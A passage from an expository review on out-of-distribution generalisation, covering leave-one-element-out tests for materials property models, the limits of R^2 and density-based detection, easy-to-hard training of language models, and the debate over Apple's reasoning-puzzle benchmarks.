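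The main property was *formation energy*, the change in energy when pure elements combine into a compound, given in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A lower value means the compound is more stable relative to its elements. The values come from quantum-mechanical calculations that start from the elements and positions of the atoms, so a model given the same information could in principle predict them almost exactly. The irreducible error should therefore be close to zero for every element, as it was for every word in SCAN. But some elements may still be harder than others for existing models with a realistic amount of data.

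### Leaving out one element at a time

Li and colleagues used three databases: the Materials Project (146,000 entries), JARVIS (76,000), and the Open Quantum Materials Database, or OQMD (about a million). Besides single elements, they left whole rows (periods) and columns (groups) of the periodic table out of training, as well as crystals with a particular symmetry. They skipped any test with fewer than 200 materials.

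They compared five kinds of model. On a random split of the Materials Project, with no element left out, the models performed as follows:

| Model | Input | Average error (eV/atom) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN, a graph neural network | Atoms, bonds and angles | 0.033 | 0.996 |
| GMP, a neural network | Electron density around the atoms | 0.052 | 0.992 |
| LLM-Prop, a language model | Text description of the crystal | 0.063 | 0.981 |
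| XGBoost, a set of boosted trees | 273 computed descriptors | 0.078 | 0.979 |
| Random forest | 273 computed descriptors | 0.090 | 0.970 |

Here $R^2$ compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average energy of the test group:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for anything worse.

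When Li and colleagues left out one chemical element at a time from the Materials Project data, ALIGNN's $R^2$ was above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, compared with 68% for boosted trees. Leaving out all crystals of one symmetry type was an easier test, and ALIGNN's $R^2$ was above 0.95 for every space group. One reason is that a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of a different symmetry class, so near-copies remain in the training data.

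Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main failures, with a negative $R^2$ for hydrogen and fluorine. Predictions were not systematically worse for elements whose removal left fewer training examples, and no single chemical attribute explained the pattern. ALIGNN predicted compounds of sulphur and chlorine well, for example, although both elements attract electrons strongly, as oxygen and fluorine do. To locate the source of the errors, Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the corrections depended mainly on which elements a compound contained and much less on how its atoms were arranged.

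### What $R^2$ hides

$R^2$ measures error relative to the spread of energies in the test group, so the same error can give very different scores. For crystals that resemble Heusler compounds, ALIGNN had an average error of 0.08 eV/atom and an $R^2$ of 0.86. The boosted trees had almost the same average error on the random split, but their $R^2$ was 0.979, probably because energies vary more across the whole database than among Heusler-like crystals.

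A model can also have a high $R^2$ and a large error. In *Learning Between the Lines*, Soyemi, Barros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the energies of alloys of twelve metals. They then added 1,170 structures of pure gold to the training data, but no gold alloys, and tested the network on alloys of gold with each of the twelve metals. Its $R^2$ was 0.993, about the same as GMP's on the random split, but its average error was 0.21 eV/atom, four times GMP's. $R^2$ measures error relative to the spread in energies, which was wide because the test included alloys squeezed or stretched to many volumes.

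The threshold of 0.95 is a weak test of whether a model has generalised. An $R^2$ of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of 22% of the group's standard deviation, while ALIGNN's 0.996 on the random split corresponds to 6%. For a group with the same spread as the whole database, ALIGNN's error could therefore more than triple and the result would still count as a success.

A low $R^2$ is ambiguous too. Let $r$ be the correlation between true and predicted energies, and let $s_y$ and $s_{\hat y}$ be their standard deviations. Expanding the squared errors gives

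$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_{\hat y}}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{\hat y} - \bar{y}}{s_y}\right)^2.$$

The second term penalises predictions that vary too much or too little, and the third penalises predictions that are too high or too low on average. If a model overestimated every energy by exactly one standard deviation, its $R^2$ would be zero even though it ranked all the compounds perfectly.

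ALIGNN systematically overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. If the energies follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.7 puts about 75% of random pairs in the right order, and one with 0.9 about 86%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may still be useful for ranking materials. That applies when comparing hydrogen compounds with each other. In a search across all materials, though, a model that overestimates their energies would tend to pass over the stable ones.

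The best linear correction removes the last two terms and leaves $r^2$. This would raise $R^2$ to about 0.81 for oxygen but only 0.49 for hydrogen, so constant bias was not the only error in the hydrogen predictions.

### New by name or new to the model

Leaving magnesium out of the training data is an extreme shift if we describe a material by its list of elements, because no training example contains magnesium. But a model may represent magnesium compounds in much the same way as compounds of calcium or zinc. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of "out of distribution" (OOD). A test set is *statistically* OOD if some attribute, such as which elements are present, has a different distribution from the training data. It is *representationally* OOD if it lies outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation.

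They drew the line between the two in four steps:

1. Train the model without the element, then record the vector it computes for each material.
2. Compress the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Place a small bell curve on every training material and add the curves up, which gives an estimate of the density of training data at any point.
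4. Count a test material as outside the training data if the density there is below 0.001.

For the tests on periods they used the boosted trees' descriptors instead of learned vectors. The share of test materials outside the training data varied enormously:

| Left out of training | Database | Share outside |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 24% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 87% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 87% |
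| All elements of the fifth period | Materials Project | 7% |
| Crystals with five or more elements | Materials Project | 8% |

In each of the first three groups, predictions were better for materials inside the training region. For oxygen compounds, $R^2$ was above 0.9 inside the region, compared with about zero outside it. For the few hydrogen compounds inside, it reached 0.8.

The last row bears on a claim by Merchant and colleagues (2023). They trained models on simpler crystals and described good predictions for crystals with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues argue that this is interpolation, since 92% of those crystals lie among the training data. The error on them was even lower than on new crystals of the kind used in training, and it fell steadily as the training set grew, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" implies. Results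 from Soyemi and colleagues also support this argument. Their network trained only on pure metals and two-metal alloys, but its average error on four-metal alloys was 0.06 eV/atom. A version also trained on three-metal alloys had the same average error but made fewer very large mistakes.

### How far density can be trusted

Density is only a rough guide to error. Li and colleagues found that average error tended to fall as density rose, but individual materials often did not follow this trend. Compressing the vectors to two dimensions also distorts distances, so the exact percentages depend on the method.

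Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested the idea more widely. They trained four kinds of graph network to predict five properties, each time leaving out a class of materials such as nitrides or cubic crystals. They then tested 15 methods for detecting the left-out materials from the network's vectors, including several based on density. Across 264 combinations, the best method had an average AUC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance.

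This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because a density method should fail to single out the left-out classes if most of them lie inside the training region. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network was no worse on the left-out class than on familiar materials. In the other 153, detection improved as the gap in error widened. The gap accounted for 45% of the variation in AUC for the best method and 21% for one based on density. So density carries some information about failure, but not enough to rely on. When Yu and colleagues withheld the networks' predictions for the most unusual-looking materials, the 15 methods achieved between 14% and 37% of the benefit of withholding the worst predictions.

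They also found that, for three of the five properties, even a classifier trained with the correct answers could not use the network's vectors to tell left-out materials from familiar ones, although their compositions could differ substantially. The network had discarded the difference. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the property, but if it does, the network will treat different materials as if they were the same. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues had described the same danger for methods that match features across domains.

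A material outside the training region is unlike anything the model learned from. More suitable data could change that, so being outside the region does not make a material intrinsically hard to predict.

### More data, larger errors

Li and colleagues trained ALIGNN on increasing numbers of OQMD materials without hydrogen. As the training set grew from about 10,000 to a million, error on materials like those in the training set kept falling, but error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold. The errors on hydrogen compounds were centred near zero with the smallest training set, then shifted upwards and spread out as the set grew.

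On the Materials Project, error on hydrogen compounds first fell and then rose as the training set grew, while error on fluorine compounds kept rising from 100 training materials to 100,000. Longer training could also raise error. With fluorine left out of JARVIS, the boosted trees' error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds of training and then climbed. But more data consistently helped for crystals with five or more elements. Li and colleagues conclude that the usual scaling laws, by which error falls predictably with more data and computation, hold for interpolation but not for materials outside the training region.

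These curves help distinguish a distribution shift from a hard test. If hydrogen compounds were just harder, a model that improved on other materials should have improved on them too, or at least got no worse. The rise in error suggests that the network was learning rules that hold for other elements but fail for hydrogen. In the example by De Silva and colleagues, extra data from the wrong source likewise reduced random error but increased bias.

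A model's error on elements left out of training depends partly on how it represents elements. Mahdavi, Honavar and Morgan (2025), in *Beyond training data*, left out eight or nine elements at a time and trained two graph networks, MACE and SchNet. In one case, MACE's error on compounds of the missing elements was 0.43 eV/atom at its lowest point in training but had risen to 0.56 by the end. When they gave MACE a list of each element's properties, the error rose only slightly.

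### How to describe an element the model has never seen

Many networks represent each element with a vector of adjustable numbers that start at random values. Training never changes the vector of an element missing from the data, so that vector is still random at test time. Mahdavi and colleagues replaced these vectors with ones computed from 58 known properties, such as atomic radius, melting point and number of valence electrons. A network can then treat an unseen element like others with similar properties.

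They tested every version on the same compounds, including a version trained with the elements present. This keeps the difficulty of the test fixed, as Koh and colleagues recommend. The errors, in eV/atom at the end of training, ranged as follows over three sets of missing elements:

| Network | Elements in training | Left out, properties given | Left out, no properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.018–0.021 | 0.069–0.108 | 0.530–0.591 |
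| SchNet | 0.070–0.079 | 0.120–0.133 | 0.321–0.519 |

Nearly all of the error without properties comes from the shift, since a network trained on the elements predicts the same compounds well. Listing the properties removes most of this error, but MACE's error is still three to six times as high as with the elements in training. The three sets do not include hydrogen, oxygen or fluorine, so leaving out even ordinary elements raises the error in a way that an $R^2$ threshold of 0.95 can miss.

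The language model in the study by Li and colleagues had a similar handicap, because it reads an element's symbol as text, with no built-in indication that magnesium resembles calcium. It was the worst of the five models in most of the tests that left out an element. It did much better in the tests that left out crystal symmetries, where every element had appeared in the training data.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, found that a model can do worse with a poor description of the elements than with none. Li also led the 2024 study. Zhao and Li tested ALIGNN with several descriptions, including a bare label for each element and a blank that made all elements look the same. With oxygen left out of training, the error was 2.83 eV/atom with labels, 0.92 with the blank, and 0.75 with the standard description, which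 sorts elements into bins by their chemical properties. Labels did worse than the blank for five of the six elements tested. How hard an element looks in a leave-one-out test therefore depends on the description as well as the element.

### Putting the missing element back

Zhao and Li then added compounds of the missing element to the training data, a few at a time, and tested on the rest. They did this for platinum, iodine and boron, which earlier work had found easier, and for hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine. The test for fluorine also left out chlorine and bromine, which makes it harder than leaving out fluorine alone.

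Adding two compounds to the training set cut the error for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%. With ten, the error was below 0.2 eV/atom for all six elements. For the three hard elements, adding ten compounds gave 85% to 95% of the improvement from adding 1,000. The choice of description also mattered much less. For oxygen, the gap between the best and worst of three descriptions shrank from about 2.5 eV/atom to 0.05.

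In a separate run, they checked whether the ten compounds had merely revealed the size of the bias. They used them to fit a linear correction to the original predictions, without retraining the network, and compared the result with full retraining. The errors in eV/atom were:

| Use of the ten compounds | Hydrogen | Fluorine, with chlorine and bromine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.622 | 1.504 |
| Linear correction only | 0.594 | 0.634 |
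| Added to the training data | 0.135 | 0.126 |

The correction removed about 60% of the error, so bias accounted for a large part of it. But retraining cut the remaining error by more than three quarters, which means the network also learned something about individual compounds.

The first and last rows are a mixed-training comparison. If we take ALIGNN's error of 0.033 on the random split as the in-distribution figure, the error for hydrogen rises by 1.589 eV/atom, of which 1.487 is the shift part and 0.102 the difficulty part. For fluorine the parts are 1.378 and 0.093, so the shift accounts for about 94% of the rise in both cases. This division is approximate because 0.033 is an average over all materials from the earlier study. The true difficulty part is probably smaller, since ten compounds are too few to show how well the network could do. For oxygen, the error falls from about 0.75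 to below 0.2, so the shift part is roughly three quarters of the rise or more.

Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen are therefore hard to predict mostly because they differ from the other elements, rather than because they are intrinsically difficult. Adding ten examples helped far more here than adding a thousand helped the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Recht and colleagues, perhaps because an element behaves similarly across many of its compounds.

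### What the network has to learn

On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer was enough because the network had already computed the features it needed. Two experiments suggest that a missing element requires more than this. Mahdavi and colleagues froze a trained network except for the vector of the missing element, then trained that vector on data that included the element. Performance on its compounds did not improve, so the rest of the network could not use a better description of the element. Zhao and Li instead froze the layer that translates the description of each element and retrained the rest on ten compounds. The results were close to full retraining for five of the six elements, but for fluorine the error was 0.229, compared with 0.126 under full retraining. Most of the learning apparently concerns how the element behaves among other atoms, which the later layers compute.

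That would also explain why examples of the pure element helped much less than compounds did in Zhao and Li's tests, though the numbers of examples were not equal. Soyemi and colleagues' network likewise had a large error on gold alloys after training on pure gold.

A model can make accurate predictions for an element after training on only some of the materials that contain it. In *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous*, Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) adapted a pretrained network to molybdenum containing small amounts of one or two other metals. In a strict test, they excluded every alloy with a given added metal from this further training. In a relaxed test, they excluded only the alloys in which that metal was the sole addition, so the network could still learn about it from alloys with two added metals. Excluding chromium, the average error was 0.076 eV/atom in the strict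 test and 0.008 eV/atom in the relaxed one. Some of this difference may arise because the relaxed test contains only the simpler alloys.

The figure for chromium rose instead, from 0.084 to 0.136 eV/atom. Fang, Qin and colleagues suggest that chromium's magnetism may be the reason, but they did not test this. If they are right, the energy of these alloys depends on a magnetic state that is not among the network's inputs, and adding more chromium alloys to the training data might not help much. Training on a random selection of all the alloys and then scoring those with chromium separately would show whether chromium is hard to predict even when the training data include it.

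## Language models trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones

Li and colleagues could leave magnesium out of training because they had a full list of the training materials. Few researchers can do the same for a large language model. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, which their developers often keep secret. Hase, Bansal and colleagues note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that even when the text is public, nobody has a reliable way to find every test question in it.

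"In-distribution" therefore usually refers only to the last stage of training, which may be fine-tuning on a few hundred examples or a handful of examples in the prompt. A question that is OOD in this sense may still have appeared in the pre-training text, along with its answer. If similar questions appeared there, pre-training works like mixed training in unknown proportions, and a small drop in performance may only mean that the test was not new to the model.

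Competition problems show how hard it is to tell whether a model scores lower because a test is harder or because it is less familiar. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared language models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. The models did worse on the 2025 exam, but human contestants did better on it, which suggests that it was not harder. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that some of the 2024 problems were in the training data. Different people sat the two exams, so the human scores are only a rough control.

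### Easy questions as training data

Hase and colleagues asked whether a model can learn to answer hard questions from easy examples. This matters because people often can't label hard questions reliably. In one set of specialised questions, people who had a PhD or were working towards one got up to 40% of the physics problems wrong.

They compared three versions of a model on the same hard questions: one given easy examples, one given hard examples, and one given none. The *supervision gap recovered* is

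$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with easy examples} - \text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with hard examples} - \text{accuracy with none}}.$$

If accuracy is 40% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 90% of the gain from hard ones, so the SGR is 90%. The model given hard examples has the same role as the test-to-test reference in WILDS. An SGR of 100% means that switching from easy to hard examples would not raise accuracy, so the remaining errors have another cause.

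The main model was Llama-2-70b, prompted with eight or ten examples. The datasets were ARC (school science), MMLU (here, high-school and college science and mathematics), StrategyQA (trivia questions that require combining several facts) and GSM8k (school arithmetic word problems).

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples and test | SGR | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
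| ARC | Experts' rating 1 | Rating 3 | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Simple recall or understanding | Analysis or evaluation | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gain. The margins of error are very wide outside ARC, partly because the gain itself is small. Across all the MMLU questions, for instance, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the data don't quite rule out, at the usual 5% level, that easy examples recover none of the gain. The estimates are more precise, at 87% to 100%, when the test includes questions of every difficulty level.

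The GSM8k results also show that a low score can come mostly from difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest problems was between 23.7% and 28.2% whether the examples in the prompt were easy, medium or hard, compared with 56.2% across all the problems. The choice of examples therefore accounts for at most 4.5 points, and most of the gap would remain with hard examples.

Ten examples can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples instead draw out knowledge from pre-training. This would explain the contrast with SCAN, where the networks started with no knowledge. They also tried trivial questions in the same format, to check whether the examples only showed the model how to lay out its answer. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so format can't be the whole explanation.

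There is some sign that easy examples help less as the gap in difficulty between training and test widens. On a college science test, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gain and examples from third grade recovered 57%.

### Wrong labels on hard questions

If hard questions are harder to label, easy ones may be the better training data even when only performance on hard questions matters. Hase and colleagues simulated this by mislabelling hard training questions at twice the rate of easy ones. On MMLU, with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features, training on easy data gave better results on hard test questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Easy data was also better more often than not when hard labels cost twice as much and the budget was fixed.

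Mistakes in the hard training labels can also inflate the SGR, because they weaken the reference model and make easy training seem to recover more of the gain than it does. Hase and colleagues could only use questions that people had managed to label well, which leaves out the cases where easy training would be most useful, such as unsolved scientific problems.

The same difficulty arises when one model has to judge another's work. Clymer and colleagues built the GENIES benchmark, described in *Generalization Analogies* (2023), to test whether such judges generalise from cases people can check to cases they can't. As in a test-to-test comparison, they used tuning on the target distribution as a reference. No training method was consistently best. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.18 from easy to hard instructions (higher is better), compared with −0.15 for a random baseline. From easy to hard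 code, it scored −0.06, compared with −0.28 for the baseline.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They think earlier studies relied too much on human ideas of difficulty, so they estimated it from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, chosen to fit

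$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

This is nearly the skill-and-difficulty model that Recht and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, with a slightly different curve.

Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest tenth helped with the next few groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the models worse at easy ones than they had been before fine-tuning.

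These results are harder to interpret than an SGR because there is no reference score. Kordi and colleagues left out the results for models trained and tested on the same group, since those would use the same questions. If training on easy questions doesn't improve results on the hardest tenth, training on hard questions might not either. On ARC, for example, almost no training group improved results on any other group. Each ARC group has only 117 questions, which may be too few to teach a model anything. The pattern on MMLU-Pro is better evidence of a shift, since neighbouring groups serve as a rough reference.

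Sorting questions by how often models fail also places faulty questions among the hardest, because a wrong answer key makes a question look extremely difficult. Kordi and colleagues checked and found five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8k, just under 4% of that tenth, which is too few to explain the results. One third-grade ARC question in the hardest tenth asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two models with around 70 billion parameters got it wrong, so the answer key may be wrong.

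More generally, how hard a problem was for models had little to do with its grade level or expert rating. Training on easy problems can therefore work well on problems that people find hard but badly on problems that models find hard, which partly explains why the two studies disagree.

### Are longer problems harder or just unfamiliar?

Synthetic problems avoid some of these complications because researchers can generate new ones of any length. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* does this with arithmetic stories, in which each step uses the result of the one before, and with puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. For one type of story, models trained on problems with one to five steps and were tested on problems with six to eighteen. The training was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The percentages of correct answers before and after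 training were:

| Model | 5 steps, before | 5 steps, after | 10 steps, before | 10 steps, after | 11 or more, before | 11 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39 | 90 | 5 | 60 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75 | 98 | 62 | 94 | 44 | 87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66 | 80 | 33 | 53 | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98 | 98 | 83 | 88 | 69 | 75 |

The main question was whether models learn better if they see easy problems first, but none of the orderings consistently beat a random mixture. Fine-tuning on written solutions sometimes left models less accurate on longer problems than they were before. However, training on short problems doubled the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on problems with eleven or more steps.

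A ten-step problem is out of distribution for these models, which trained on nothing that long, but it also has twice as many steps to get wrong as a five-step problem. If every step had the same independent chance of being right, accuracy on ten steps would be the square of accuracy on five. The four trained models would then score 81%, 96%, 64% and 96%, but they actually scored 60%, 94%, 53% and 88%. Having more steps therefore explains much of the second model's drop, while the other three also make more mistakes per step as problems get longer. The extra mistakes could come from the unfamiliar length or from having more to keep track of. A mixed-training comparison would help separate these causes, but the study does not include one.

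Small networks trained on puzzles give some clearer cases. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba networks on puzzles with up to eight disks. With twelve disks, the networks got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but how often they got the whole solution right depended on the random seed. A twelve-disk solution has 4,095 moves, so even a tiny error rate can ruin most solutions.

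*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small language models on several puzzles. The best one solved 97% of block-stacking problems of familiar sizes and 81% of larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, it solved only one of nine familiar-size puzzles, a puzzle that needed a single move, and none of the larger ones. Its failure on the larger puzzles is weak evidence about generalisation, because it had not learned the smaller ones.

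### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about such tests concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple released in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues tested "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places;
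- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present;
- Blocks World, in which stacks of blocks have to be rearranged.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. On River Crossing it mostly happened at three pairs, which take only 11. Near that point the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

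A collapse of this kind does not by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning. Suppose that it gets each move right with a fixed probability and that one wrong move spoils the solution:

| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

A model with a constant error rate per move would show a sharp drop in its success rate as disks are added, but this does not fully explain Apple's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which implies an error rate of about one in a thousand moves or less. At that rate, it should still have solved most eight-disk puzzles, so its error rate must have risen as the puzzles grew.

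### Which objections held

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. Lawsen's clearest point was that some puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from the revised paper, but replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, so the main result stood.

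A replication makes that result look less general. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

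The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, so the success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. This takes 197 crossings, but they repeat one simple routine. With five pairs and three seats, there is no such simple routine, and very few sequences of crossings work.

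Lawsen's second objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution some 82,000, while Apple's limit was 64,000. So the objection holds for thirteen disks or more, and Apple removed those cases too. It can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models write out the full list again at every step. He corrected this and argued instead that models choose to stop early, quoting one model's output, which gave the reason for stopping as "to avoid making this too long".

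That may happen in some cases, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50. An illegal move is a mistake regardless of how long the full answer would be. Two later studies also count against the objection. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) set a limit of 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and found that no answer was cut off.

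The third objection concerns what the puzzle measures. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the fifteen-disk puzzle, and nearly all the programs in his small trial were correct. He took this as evidence that the models understood the solution and only struggled to type it out. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so reproducing one shows little. Both points seem fair. Apple tested whether models could carry out a procedure for hundreds of steps without error, which is a different skill from writing the procedure.

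Apple's strongest evidence that the models are bad at carrying out procedures is that giving them the algorithm did not help. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. For Checker Jumping, however, the supplied algorithm is a search that tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so following it step by step is hardly easier than solving the puzzle without it.

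Blocks World also had a smaller problem. According to Lawsen, the prompt required the minimum number of moves, which is much harder than finding any solution, although the grader accepted any solution. The prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer includes this requirement.

None of this settles whether large puzzles are out of distribution for the models or just harder. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models fail so early in River Crossing because the web contains few examples with many pairs, and they say nobody can rank puzzles by difficulty for a model without knowing its training data. A comparison with a model trained on larger puzzles would help, but nobody in the dispute ran one.

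### Puzzles in 2026

Newer models do better on some of these puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on tasks like Blocks World. A system of language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, once puzzles passed some size. Improvements on one puzzle did not carry over to others, much as Boglioni and colleagues found for different OOD tests. Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning should degrade gradually, so a sudden drop suggests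 shallow pattern matching. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a sudden drop for any model that makes occasional mistakes, because the chance of success is the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves.

Progress since then has been fast. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles on each of three benchmarks in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of very hard sudokus, all the hard puzzles of a type called Snowflake, and 26% of hard mazes. These scores show how quickly an apparent limit can disappear, but not how many disks the newer models could handle, because these aren't Apple's puzzles.

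### Checking the test first

Researchers can easily catch some faults in a puzzle test by running a conventional program before they test any model. The program can confirm that each puzzle has a solution, which would have exposed the impossible crossings. It can also give the length of a solution, so researchers can check whether an answer fits within the output limit. Kordi and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens per answer, which may be too few for the competition problems in one of their datasets.

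The grader also needs to be tested on answers known to be right or wrong. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the opposite colour. The grader that Utsho and colleagues describe checks that the jumped square is occupied but doesn't check the colour of the checker on it, so it would accept some illegal solutions. Mistakes like this can raise scores, whereas the wrong labels in image test sets usually lower them.

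It also helps to report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. Of the 50 sudokus in the October test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 and hit the output limit on 14. Its score is 54% if those 14 count as failures and 75% if they are left out, and it could have been as high as 82% with a higher output limit. Six attempts by GPT-6 Astra and 11 by GPT-6.1 Sol ended in an error at the company providing access to the model, so they are not evidence of how well either model solves sudokus.
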